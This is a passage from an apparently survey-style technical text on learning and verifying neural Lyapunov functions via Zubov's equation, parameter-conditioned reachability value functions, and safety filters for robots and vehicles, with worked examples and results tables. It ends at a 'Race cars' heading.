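Some controllers have to return a system to a resting state instead of keeping it away from failures. For example, a power grid has to return to normal operation after a fault. Such a resting state is an equilibrium, where f(x) = 0 and the system stays unless disturbed. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system returns to the equilibrium. Researchers learn this region much as they learn a reachability value function, by training a network to solve a differential equation and then using a solver to prove that the result is valid.

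The classical tool is a Lyapunov function W, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along trajectories. If W falls at every state of a bounded set W ≤ c except the equilibrium, no trajectory can leave the set, because W would have to rise. Every trajectory that starts in the set therefore converges to the equilibrium, so the set belongs to the region of attraction, but it may be only a small part of it.

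### An equation whose solution marks the boundary

The system ẋ = −x + x³ has an equilibrium at 0. Trajectories that start between −1 and 1 converge to it, and those that start outside [−1, 1] diverge to infinity. The function x² is a Lyapunov function on the interval (−1, 1) because its rate of change along trajectories is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative except at 0. The same condition holds on any smaller interval around 0, so meeting it doesn't show how far the region of attraction extends.

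Vladimir Zubov replaced the condition that W must fall with an equation for how fast it falls:

∇W · f = −Ψ(x)(1 − W), with W(0) = 0.

The designer chooses Ψ, which must be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. With Ψ = 2x², the solution in the example is W = x², which reaches 1 at the boundary |x| = 1. Outside the region, W equals 1.

By Zubov's theorem, the set where W < 1 is the whole region of attraction. The equation makes 1 − W change at the rate Ψ(1 − W) along a trajectory, and the theorem requires Ψ to stay above some positive number away from the equilibrium. If W starts below 1, then 1 − W keeps growing while the state is away from the equilibrium. Since 1 − W can never exceed 1, its growth must slow to zero, which can happen only as the state approaches the equilibrium. If W starts at 1, then 1 − W stays at zero, so the state never approaches the equilibrium, where 1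 − W equals 1.

W can also be computed from simulations. Let ω(x) be a running cost, such as the squared distance from the equilibrium, and let U(x) be the total cost over the infinite future when starting from x. U is finite inside the region of attraction and infinite outside. The formula W = 1 − e^(−U) compresses U to the range from 0 to 1, and Ψ then equals ω. In the example, U = −ln(1 − x²), which is 1.7 at x = 0.9 and grows without limit as x approaches 1.

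The solution can have a kink at the boundary. In the example, its slope is 2 just inside x = 1 and 0 outside, and halving the running cost makes the inner slope infinite. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, on a bounded region, W is still the only viscosity solution with the correct boundary values. It also shows that, outside any small ball around the equilibrium, the error of an approximate solution goes to zero as its largest residual and its boundary error go to zero. As with DeepReach, training does not guarantee that the largest residual becomes small.

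### Training, then proving in two parts

Liu and colleagues train a small tanh network, usually with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The loss is the sum of the mean squared residual of Zubov's equation at 300,000 random points, the error at the boundary, and the error on simulated data. To generate the data, they simulate trajectories, add up the running cost along each one, and convert the total into a value of W.

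The simulated data matter because the constant function W = 1 satisfies Zubov's equation everywhere. The condition W(0) = 0 rules out this function, but not one that equals 1 everywhere except in a narrow dip at the equilibrium. In the example, let W = x²/w² for |x| ≤ w and 1 elsewhere. Its mean squared residual on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 is about 0.53w. With w = 0.001, the residual is nearly zero, although the function gives a region a thousand times too narrow.

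Verification needs a separate argument near the equilibrium. The rate at which W falls shrinks to zero there, and dReal's numerical tolerance then produces false counterexamples. Liu and colleagues therefore write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A contains the slopes of f at the equilibrium and g is the remainder. If the linear part is stable, the equation PA + AᵀP = −Q gives a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx for it, with Q usually the identity matrix. This function also works for the full system on a set xᵀPx ≤ c if, throughout that set,

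2‖P · Dg(x)‖ ≤ r,

where Dg contains the slopes of g and r is slightly less than the smallest eigenvalue of Q. The left side is zero at the equilibrium and the right side is not, so dReal can check the condition there. In the example, A = −1, g = x³ and P = 1/2, so the condition is 3x² ≤ r, which holds up to about |x| = 0.577.

For the rest of the region, dReal has to prove three statements about the network W_N:

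- W_N falls by at least a fixed rate wherever c₁ ≤ W_N ≤ c₂.
- The set W_N ≤ c₁ lies inside the region already certified by the quadratic function.
- The set W_N ≤ c₂ does not touch the edge of the box in which the solver works.

Every trajectory that starts with W_N ≤ c₂ then enters the quadratic region and converges. A bisection search finds the largest c₂ for which the proof succeeds. With the exact solution of the example, any c₂ below 1 would work. But the rate of decrease at W = c is 2c(1 − c), which falls from 0.095 at c = 0.95 to 0.02 at c = 0.99, so a small error in the network's slopes is enough to make the proof fail close to the boundary.

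In discrete time, a trajectory could jump over the edge of the box in one step. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore keeps the level below the function's lowest value among the states outside the box that a trajectory might reach in one step.

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) implements the method as a Python tool. The usual alternative is the sum-of-squares method, which uses convex optimisation to find a polynomial Lyapunov function. The table compares the verified regions as shares of the region of attraction. The polynomials have degree six, and all times are from a 2020 laptop without a GPU.

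| System (2 variables) | Level c₂ | Network | Sum of squares | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1 | 0.898 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 494 s | 973 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 3 | 0.640 | 85.1% | 70.9% | 502 s | 442 s |
| Two-machine power system | 0.742 | 82.5% | 18.5% | 473 s | 3,375 s |

The Van der Pol oscillator is a standard test system in which μ controls the strength of the nonlinearity. The network's advantage is small at μ = 1 and grows with μ. The power system contains a sine term, which the sum-of-squares method had to replace with a Taylor polynomial, so the comparison there partly reflects the limits of polynomials. Raising the polynomial's degree did not seem to help.

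*Data-Driven Domain of Attraction Estimation via Convergent Koopman-Zubov Approximation* (2026) objects that such training is non-convex, so its results may not be consistent, and that verification takes a lot of computation. The first objection is weak for these three systems, since the results in the LyZNet paper differ from those in the table by less than one percentage point. The second is stronger, since the power system took almost an hour with only two variables.

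### Twenty variables, four at a time

dReal cannot handle much larger systems as a whole. On a ten-variable test system, Liu and colleagues stopped it after 12 hours without a result, even though the candidate was a simple quadratic function. When they split the system into ten one-variable parts, the proof took 23 seconds and certified every state with all variables between −5 and 5. A larger cube would not work. At x₁ = −5, the first variable's own dynamics pull it inwards at a rate of 5, and the other variables can push it outwards at the same rate.

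Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, apply this idea to a network of ten weakly coupled Van der Pol oscillators with 20 variables in total. They train one Zubov neural network per oscillator, ignoring the couplings. The solver then bounds how fast each neighbour can raise an oscillator's function W_i, a problem in four variables. Next it checks that W_i still falls when all these bounds are added to its rate of change without the couplings, a problem in two variables. If this holds for all ten oscillators, none of them can be the first to leave its set.

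The couplings force the sets to shrink. The table gives the factor by which Liu and colleagues had to multiply the levels verified for the separate oscillators.

| Couplings | Network per oscillator | Scale, network | Scale, sum of squares | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser | 2 layers of 20 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 5.1 h |
| | 2 layers of 30 | 0.33 | | 10.7 h |
| | 3 layers of 10 | 0.29 | | 12.9 h |
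| Denser | 2 layers of 20 | Failed | 0.09 | 0.8 h |
| | 2 layers of 30 | 0.23 | | 10.0 h |
| | 3 layers of 10 | 0.21 | | 9.9 h |

The largest certified region is much smaller than the results for the separate oscillators suggest. If the functions were quadratic, a scale of 0.33 would reduce each oscillator's area to a third, and the volume in 20 dimensions to 0.33¹⁰, or about 0.0015%. The coupled system's true region of attraction is unknown, so this percentage does not measure how much of it the method recovers. The approach also depends on weak couplings between small parts, which a single quadrotor does not have.

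### Error bounds and difficult equilibria

The comparison bound for reachability, ρ₁ + ρ₂τ, is useless over an infinite horizon. Even a tiny residual can add up to an infinite error, because a trajectory takes forever to reach its equilibrium. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, avoids this by measuring the residual relative to the running cost. Let Û be a learned approximation of the total cost U. If its residual ∇Û · f + ω is at most ρω in size everywhere, with ρ < 1, then

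|Û − U| ≤ ρU.

The proof adds up the residual along a trajectory, and the sum is at most ρ times the total cost, which is finite. If only the upper bound holds, so that the residual never exceeds ρω, Û is still a valid Lyapunov function.

Liu certified the bound for a two-variable pendulum using α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on linear bound propagation. Increasing the network from 100 to 800 neurons reduced the best ρ from 0.0016 to 0.000018 and lengthened the proof from 23 seconds to eight minutes.

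The system ẋ = −x³ returns to 0 from everywhere, but its linear part is zero, so linearisation gives no quadratic function to start from. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, multiplies a known local Lyapunov function by e^(N(x) − N(0)), where N is the network. Whatever the weights are, the product is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases along trajectories near it. Liu also proves that such networks can certify sets that together fill the whole region of attraction.

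One test system had a leading part for which no polynomial Lyapunov function exists. α,β-CROWN verified a region of attraction for this system in 53 seconds on an H100 GPU, while dReal took 346 seconds with 48 parallel jobs. For the two-machine power system, α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds and dReal took 1,045. For a ten-variable system, Liu could only check the condition at random points. None of the roughly one million points violated it, but this does not prove that the condition holds everywhere.

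*Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026) addresses systems whose equations are unknown. It learns the dynamics and W together from data, and adjusts the component of the learned dynamics along ∇W so that Zubov's equation holds exactly. This removes the residual for the learned model, but the real system may still behave differently.

### Learning the controller as well

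For a system with inputs, the corresponding set contains every state from which some control can bring the system to the equilibrium. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, write the dynamics as ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u and solve

min over u of { ∇W · (f + Bu) + (1 − W)(q + uᵀRu) } = 0,

where q is the cost of being away from the equilibrium and uᵀRu is the cost of the control effort. Again, W < 1 marks the whole set. The training data come from Pontryagin's maximum principle. The numerical solver found a trajectory for only about half of 3,000 random starting states, so the equation had to guide the network elsewhere. A network trained on the data alone failed to extrapolate to a much larger region, while the one trained with the equation succeeded.

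The solver needs to check only the states where ∇W · B = 0, because the input cannot influence W there and f alone has to lower it. At every other state, a strong enough input can lower W. This reasoning assumes that inputs have no limits. On a controlled Van der Pol system, Liu and colleagues verified W up to a level of 0.8334 and the network's own controller up to 0.8317.

They also found that some popular benchmarks don't need a network. Earlier work had trained a network with 1,545 parameters on a pendulum, but a quadratic function works from every state, and the proof took 10 milliseconds. A quadratic function also works from every state for a 12-variable chain of masses and springs, and that proof took less than a second.

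*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) builds the limits of real motors into the controller network and trains the network together with W in two stages.

The first stage estimates the region. Uniform samples would rarely land in it, since for a cart balancing a pole the final region fills less than 1% of the training box. The method therefore uses gradient steps to move half of the points into the current estimate of the region and the other half to places where W is close to 1. It also enlarges the box whenever successful trajectories leave it. To avoid simulating until the system settles, it takes its data from

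W(x) = tanh( α ∫₀ᵀ |x(t)|ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T)) ),

where T can be as short as 0.01 s and the network itself supplies W(x(T)).

The second stage searches for states where W fails to decrease and trains on them. Both stages are necessary. On the cart-pole, the first stage alone produced a controller that succeeded in every simulation, but no proof. Neither the second stage alone nor the full method with random sampling produced anything usable.

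Li and colleagues also extended α,β-CROWN to handle the slopes in the decrease condition. The verifier adjusts the levels c₁ and c₂ during the proof, so it does not have to restart for each candidate. The table compares the average volumes with those from the best of three earlier methods.

| System | Variables | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Evidence | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
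| Van der Pol | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | Proof | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | Proof | 3.0 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, high torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof | 21 h | No result |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | Counterexample search | – | – |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 43,100 | Counterexample search | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | – | 1.2 billion | Simulated trajectories | – | – |

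The differences in width are much smaller than the volume ratios. For the planar quadrotor, a ratio of 150,000 in six dimensions means the region is about seven times as wide along each axis, and for the cart-pole, a ratio of 330 means it is about four times as wide. The earlier methods also worked in discrete time and in fixed training boxes, which limited how far their regions could grow.

The proofs show that trajectories enter a small set around the equilibrium, W ≤ c₁, and stay in it, but not that they converge to the equilibrium itself. The proofs exclude this set because the network is not exactly zero at the equilibrium. For the planar quadrotor, the verifier took 58 hours to prove only that trajectories cannot leave the set W ≤ 0.2. For the 12-variable quadrotor, a million simulated trajectories all converged, but longer searches still often found states where W does not decrease.

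### Why the proofs have more room than in reachability

CARe follows the same pattern of training and proof, but a Zubov function tolerates larger errors. Under the best control, an exact long-horizon reachability value often stays constant, as it does for the braking car, so a small error in the learned slopes can make the value fall and invalidate the proof. An exact Zubov function falls at the rate Ψ(1 − W), so a learned one still falls when its slopes are moderately wrong. This margin is zero only at the equilibrium, where the proof uses linearisation instead, and at the boundary of the region.

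The verifier can exclude states near the boundary. If the proof fails at a level of 0.9, it can try 0.8 with the same network, and a successful proof still certifies a smaller part of the region of attraction. Raising the threshold of a reachability function does not create slack in the same way, because the exact value can also be constant further inside the safe set.

These advantages depend on a known equilibrium and an infinite horizon. Two aircraft avoiding each other, for example, have no equilibrium to return to. Convergence also does not guarantee safety, since a drone can hit a wall on its way to a stable hover. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, Meng and Liu (2025) therefore prescribe the values of W on the boundary of the safe set, so that one verified network certifies both convergence and safety.

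*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) uses a version of Zubov's equation with state constraints and notes that its update rule has the same form as a safety value function's. The paper also considers systems that settle on a set of states instead of a single point. The usual linearisation does not provide a starting region for such sets, so the method constructs one for its own class of controllers.

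## Value functions that take parameters and surroundings as inputs

A learned value function applies to one failure set, one set of control limits and one disturbance bound. If rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the unsafe region at 10 m/s grows from 10 m to 16.7 m, but the network trained for the dry road still labels distances between 10 m and 16.7 m as safe. Retraining usually takes hours, and a robot that meets a new obstacle cannot wait that long. Several groups therefore train one network for a family of problems and give it the changing conditions as inputs.

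### A parameter as a state that never changes

The simplest way is to add the braking limit a to the state, with the rule ȧ = 0. The Hamiltonian becomes

H = max over u, from 0 to a, of { −v · ∂V/∂p − u · ∂V/∂v + 0 · ∂V/∂a }.

The last term vanishes, so at each fixed a the network must satisfy the same inequality as before. For a long horizon, the solution is still V = p − v²/(2a), now a function of three variables. When a sensor detects a wet road, the filter evaluates the network at a = 3 and gets the new values and slopes immediately. On a grid, the extra axis would multiply the number of points by about a hundred.

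Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, train DeepReach on such extended systems. Each training sample consists of a random state, time and parameter value, and the parameter can change l, H or both. In their version of Air3D, the parameter is the evader's maximum turn rate. Training took 75 minutes on one GPU, only slightly longer than training with a fixed turn rate.

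In one simulation, an engine fault cuts this turn rate from 5 to 2.5 rad/s, and the unsafe region grows to include the current state. The parameter-conditioned controller starts evading at once, and the vehicles narrowly miss each other. A controller that keeps using the old value function continues towards its goal, reacts too late and collides. The escape also depended on luck, because the state was unsafe at the reduced turn rate and became safe again only when the fault ended.

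Borquez and colleagues also landed a rocket on a drifting platform and steered a robot around a person whose path was uncertain. Their largest problem adds three collision distances to the nine state variables of the three-vehicle game. They illustrate each case with single trajectories or cross-sections and give no error rates or guarantees.

The rule ȧ = 0 also means that the value function is computed as if the parameter never changes. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s on a dry road, but the last 6 m are wet. The dry-road value is 2, but after 6 m of full braking the car is still moving at 6.3 m/s. It needs 6.7 m to stop on the wet stretch, so it hits the wall.

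### Wind that grows along the way

Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, address this problem for drones that fly down between buildings into stronger wind. A drone that moves through a varying wind field experiences a wind that varies in time. Their network therefore learns values for a disturbance bound that grows at a constant rate w until it reaches a known maximum d_max. In terms of the time to go, the bound is

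|d| ≤ max{0, d_max − wτ}.

The rate w is an input to the network. If the wind currently accelerates the drone at 0.5 m/s², the maximum is 2 m/s² and the wind's push is growing by 0.5 m/s² per second, the wind can reach its maximum in three seconds, so the filter reads the value at τ = 3. By then, the drone must be in a fallback region where it can stay safe even in the strongest wind, such as the open sky above the buildings. This requirement makes the task a reach-avoid problem.

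The wind at the drone cannot grow faster than the drone's top speed times the steepest change of wind per metre. Assuming this rate everywhere is safe but very cautious. Tonkens and colleagues instead use the highest rate among recent measurements, which gives up the safety guarantee because the wind can grow faster later.

They simulated a drone with four state variables on 50 flights in random wind fields. The baselines used a value function either for the current wind strength, as if it were constant, or for the maximum wind everywhere.

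| Assumption about the wind | Value function | Flights with a safety violation | Mean closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its current strength | Grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Stays at its current strength | DeepReach | 90% | 1.19 |
| Always at its maximum | Grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Keeps growing at the recent rate | Grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Keeps growing at the recent rate | DeepReach | 34% | 1.02 |

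Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 2% and 34% to errors in the learned values, since many of the violations happened outside the windy areas. The grid version was also slightly more cautious, because it rounded the measured rate up to the next of five stored rates. In tests on a real drone, with artificial wind added to the velocity measurements, the drone completed all five flights without crashing when it used the new method, but crashed in four of five when it used the network that assumed constant wind.

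### From obstacle maps to value functions

Obstacles are harder to describe with a few numbers. Three discs need nine inputs (two coordinates and a radius for each), and a network built for three discs cannot accept a fourth. A neural operator avoids this limit because its input is a whole function. In *HJRNO*, Li and Chen (2025) train neural operators to predict the long-horizon value function from the target function l, sampled across the map. One of their two designs, the Fourier neural operator, breaks a map into waves, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up again. Every layer can therefore combine information from the whole map, and the same weights work at different resolutions.

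Li and Chen generated 100 to 300 random examples per task and solved them on a grid. On new shapes, the relative error was 0.2% to 4.4%. A prediction took 1 to 5 milliseconds, while the grid solver took 0.05 to 2.6 seconds. The operator treats speed and heading as fixed inputs, so these times may cover only one slice of the value function. The training data also come from a grid, and the test systems have only three or four variables.

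Solving for each obstacle separately and taking the smallest value misses unsafe states, just as treating vehicles in pairs does. A robot close to two pillars may be able to avoid either one but not both. Jang and Xiao prove that the smallest single-obstacle value is never below the true value, so any error overstates safety.

*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) compared a Fourier operator with parameter-conditioned DeepReach on a task with three state variables, where the goal was to reach a safe region among three obstacles. The operator missed 1.1% of the true reach-avoid set and DeepReach missed 15.1%. However, the operator wrongly included states amounting to 0.19% of that set, about twice DeepReach's 0.09%. The operator was trained on grid solutions, while DeepReach was trained using only the equation.

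In *RA-PI-DeepONet*, Kokolakis, Varghese and colleagues (2026) train an operator using only the equation, without solved examples. They also prove that the true value changes by no more than the largest change in the function describing the obstacles. So if a sensor misplaces obstacles by up to 10 cm, subtracting 10 cm from the exact safety value is enough to account for the error. The theorem does not bound the network's own error.

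A network can also take the robot's observations of its surroundings as input. Derajić uses a hypernetwork, which processes each observation once and produces a smaller network that the controller can query many times. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of input for a car with eight state variables. Its network receives the track boundaries ahead, the friction coefficient and the size of the disturbance. In simulation, the network kept the car within the boundaries of 11 unfamiliar tracks at every tested friction level. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rates for networks trained on each track.

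### Reading only the nearby obstacles

Jang and Xiao replace l with min{l, c}, where c is a small positive cap. They prove that the value function then becomes min{V, c}, which is positive exactly where V is, so the safe set stays the same. The cap makes distant obstacles irrelevant. A robot with top speed v can get at most vτ closer to an obstacle within the horizon τ, so an obstacle more than vτ + c away stays more than c away and cannot lower min{l, c}. Without the cap, the nearest obstacle would affect V at any distance. Their test car has a speed of 0.6, a horizon of 1 and a cap of 0.2, so the network needs information only about obstacles within 0.8.

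The network receives these obstacles as up to six discs, with positions measured relative to the robot and its heading. If there are more, the program replaces pairs with the smallest disc that covers both, which can only lower the value. Six discs and the time to go make up 19 numbers. Jang and Xiao prove that the residual in any scene equals the residual for the matching set of 19 numbers, so the network can train in small scenes and work in large ones.

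The paper states that training can sweep this space exhaustively, but a grid with ten points per axis would need 10¹⁹ points. Each search for counterexamples scans 4,096 random windows, adjusts them to increase the violation and saves the 64 worst for further training. Like *ConDR*, the method trains towards a subsolution by subtracting a positive amount from l. It computes four such functions and returns their maximum, because the maximum of subsolutions is also a subsolution.

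Subsolutions never label an unsafe state safe, and Jang and Xiao prove that subsolutions can also come arbitrarily close to V on the safe set. The proofs do not show that the trained network is a subsolution, and Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee for it. The proofs also assume no disturbance.

For the car, which has three state variables, Jang and Xiao retrained several of the earlier methods on the same kind of obstacles. The table covers nine groups of scenes with at most six discs in any window. The last column gives the recovery on two large scenes after Lin and Bansal's sampling test raised each threshold to allow a violation rate of at most 0.1%.

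| Method | Safe set recovered | Groups with false-safe states | Highest collision rate | Large scenes, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Chen | 98.0–99.8% | 9 | 14.6% | 19% |
| Muenprasitivej and Aksaray | 59.3–95.1% | 2 | 1.2% | 27% |
| Borquez and colleagues, with exact terminal condition | 94.4–99.9% | 6 | 0.6% | 66% |
| Smallest single-disc value | 98.5–99.8% | 6 | 1.1% | 84% |
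| Jang and Xiao | 96.7–99.9% | 0 | 0% | 98% |

The large scenes have 6.5 times the area of the training scenes and contain 36 discs. Some baselines needed their inputs converted for these scenes, and several had less training time. However, the parameter-conditioned network and the single-disc method also had false-safe states in ordinary scenes with two discs.

Jang and Xiao's network took 5.2 hours to train once, and then 0.03 to 10 milliseconds to prepare for a new scene. A grid solver took 53 to 248 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many uses when there are only three variables. DeepReach, trained separately for each scene, took 10 to 48 minutes to remove all false-safe states.

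Recovery fell to between 86% and 94% in three more crowded groups, where the program had to merge discs. One scene had 784 false-safe grid points, and at all of them the window contained a merged disc larger than any in training. A simple range check can detect such discs.

The results for a ten-variable quadrotor are less clear. The next table compares the method with the parameter-conditioned network. Recovery refers to states from which at least one of about a thousand simulated control sequences avoided every obstacle. The last column gives the share of states still labelled safe after correction.

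| Scenes | Method | Recovery | Collisions | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Borquez and colleagues | 99.8% | 0.11% | 91.5% |
| | Jang and Xiao | 99.6% | 0.01% | 89.1% |
| Dense | Borquez and colleagues | 98.8% | 0.49% | 60.9% |
| | Jang and Xiao | 85.8% | 0.13% | 50.2% |
| Large room | Borquez and colleagues | 98.0% | 0.16% | 68.5% |
| | Jang and Xiao | 96.9% | 0.02% | 78.1% |

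Jang and Xiao's network collides less often than the parameter-conditioned network in every setting, but after correction it keeps more states only in the large room. Its lower collision rate also depends on the share of points at which training allows it to violate the inequality, which Jang and Xiao lowered from 0.1% for the car to 0.01% for the quadrotor. At 0.1%, their network collided more often than the parameter-conditioned one in the sparse scenes (0.16%) and the large room (0.18%).

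### Rare configurations and average guarantees

A large error is easier to miss when one network covers many problems. Suppose the network for the braking car is trained on many road conditions, and 0.1% of its samples are from icy roads with a = 1 m/s². If the network predicts values for icy roads as if a were 2 m/s², then at a speed of 10 m/s it puts the boundary at 25 m instead of 50 m. The residual there is 5 m/s, but it adds only 0.005 m/s to the average over all samples. The training loss hardly changes, even though every icy road has a 25-metre band of false-safe states at that speed.

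A sampling test can hide the same error if it draws road conditions along with states. Sahin and colleagues note that the usual guarantees apply to a single set of dynamics and constraints, and that extending them to a range of conditions takes more work, so they treat their network as uncertified.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray use two tests. Before deployment, they draw random obstacle maps and starting states together and look for a threshold at which at most 0.5% of rollouts fail. This limit is an average over maps, so it would still hold if every rollout failed on one map in 200 and none failed elsewhere. When the robot detects a new obstacle, a second test draws about 7,650 states for the current map only. It allows a failure rate of 5%, ten times higher, but its guarantee applies to that map specifically. Both tests divide β by the number of thresholds tried.

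Their rollouts contain no disturbance. To make the guarantee cover worst-case disturbances, the program subtracts the largest possible drift from every clearance, as in Li and colleagues' method for certifying a ball of states. In this case, the drift is about 0.55 m after eight seconds.

If no threshold passes the second test, the robot falls back on the threshold from the first test. In simulations with disturbances, this happened for 6 of 2,367 sets, or 0.25%. The average is least informative about these cases, because the robot uses the fallback only where the network has just performed badly. If random maps triggered the fallback equally often, every rollout on those maps could fail without violating the 0.5% guarantee. In a separate test of the fallback threshold on 4,000 random maps, with one rollout each, two rollouts failed to reach the safe region in time and none collided.

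## Safety filters on robots and vehicles

On a real machine, a safety filter has to cope with noisy sensors, delays and an imperfect model as well as the network's own errors. In each control cycle, the robot estimates its state from its sensors, evaluates the network and computes the gradient of V by automatic differentiation. It then compares V with a threshold and either passes on the nominal command or changes it. The filter in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* needed only about 3 ms per cycle on a full-size car.

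### Switching and blending

A filter that switches to the optimal safe control at the threshold can chatter, meaning it alternates rapidly between the nominal command and an extreme one, because the optimal safe control is usually an input at its limit. Suppose the braking car approaches the wall at 10 m/s on the road with an unknown slope. The value function is computed for the worst slope, so V = p − v²/8 and the unsafe region begins at 12.5 m. If the road is level, full braking slows the car more than it would on the worst slope, and V rises by about 0.125 m in a 0.05 s cycle. Once V is above the threshold, the filter releases the brake and V drops by 0.5 m in the next cycle, so the car brakes fully in about four cycles out of five.

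Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe two smoother filters. One also waits for the threshold, but then applies the safe command closest to the nominal one. This helps when several commands are safe. In the braking example, only full braking keeps V from falling on the worst slope, so this filter would chatter too. The other, a blending filter, solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

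minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to (min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)) ≥ −γ(V − δ).

Here u_nom is the nominal command, and V is the long-horizon value, which no longer depends on τ. The constraint lets V fall quickly far from the boundary but only slowly near it. If the inputs enter the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve within milliseconds. With γ = 1 per second and δ = 0, the filter starts to brake at 25 m. On the level road, the braking builds up smoothly to about 3 m/s² and eases off as the car slows. The drawback is that this filter intervenes earlier than the switching filter, which would not brake until 12.5 m. A larger γ delays the intervention, to 15 m for γ = 5.

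In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), one parameter sets how aggressively a robot hand's safety filter overrides the nominal policy near the boundary.

### What the threshold has to cover

The threshold could be zero if the value function were exact, control were continuous and sensing were perfect. Practitioners often raise it to allow for numerical errors and latency (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*).

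For the car at 10 m/s on a level road, with V = p − v²/10, a delay of 50 ms reduces the safety margin by up to 0.5 m. A position error of 10 cm adds 0.1 m to this loss, and a 2% loss of braking adds 0.2 m. The speed sensor contributes the most. If it reads 9.5 m/s instead of 10, V is almost 1 m too high. A threshold of about 1.8 m would cover all four errors at this speed, before any allowance for the network's own error.

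### A quadruped in unfamiliar surroundings

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) built a filter for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, that works with different walking controllers and among unfamiliar obstacles. They model the robot as a car with a position and a heading. The model's inputs are a forward speed of up to 2 m/s and a turn rate of up to 2 rad/s, which the walking controller converts into leg movements. They treat any difference between the commanded and actual motion as a disturbance.

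This model has only three state variables, so a grid solver could compute V for 1,000 random scenes with up to ten round obstacles each. The network learned the grid's values and slopes. Its inputs are a lidar scan with 100 beams, the position and heading relative to where the scan was taken, and separate disturbance bounds for position and heading.

The robot estimates these bounds as it walks. It compares its motion with the model's prediction over a sliding two-second window. It then discards the most extreme fifth of the errors and sets each bound two standard deviations above the mean of the rest. On a slippery floor the errors grow, the predicted V falls, and the filter intervenes earlier. When V reaches the threshold, the filter chooses the command closest to the nominal one that keeps V from falling even under the worst disturbance within the bounds. If no command can do this, it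 accepts a small violation at a high penalty.

Lin and colleagues set the threshold to 0.49 m using a conformal test on ten million samples. With near certainty, the network overestimates the grid's value by more than 0.49 m in at most 1% of cases. This guarantee applies to the 100 simulated validation scenes that supplied the samples, not to a real building. It also covers only the values, while the filter uses their slopes to choose its commands.

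In the main hardware test, the robot walked through a maze of walls and round obstacles. Lin and colleagues combined two planners with two walking controllers, and also tested ABS-Agile, a learned controller that handles both planning and walking. The sampling planner avoids obstacles, while the naive planner heads straight for the goal. They ran each controller ten times on the normal floor and ten times with an oil-soaked tarp in front of the first obstacle. The table gives the number of collisions.

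| Nominal controller | Normal, no filter | Normal, filter | Slippery, no filter | Slippery, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS-Agile | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Sampling planner, learned walking | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Naive planner, learned walking | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Sampling planner, Unitree walking | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Naive planner, Unitree walking | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 31 | 1 | 48 | 9 |

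Three filtered runs also timed out. The safety system designed specifically for ABS-Agile had one collision on the normal floor and eight on the slippery one.

Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to learning errors, disturbances beyond the estimated bounds, and the delay before a change in the floor affects those bounds. The collisions were concentrated on the slippery floor, which fits the last two explanations because the bounds can grow only after the robot has begun to slip.

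In simulation, the filter depended heavily on both its safety margins, the disturbance estimate and the nonzero threshold. With the naive planner and learned walking, the robot collided in 80 of 100 runs without the filter and in 8 with it. Removing the disturbance estimate raised the number of collisions from 8 to 79, and setting the threshold to zero raised it to 55. The full filter was active 47% of the time, and it reduced the average speed in successful runs from 1.70 to 1.04 m/s.

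The filter was too conservative to be useful in narrow corridors, so Lin and colleagues set the threshold to zero there and ignored lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. As a result, the corridor demonstrations did not have even the guarantee that held for the validation scenes.

### Race cars

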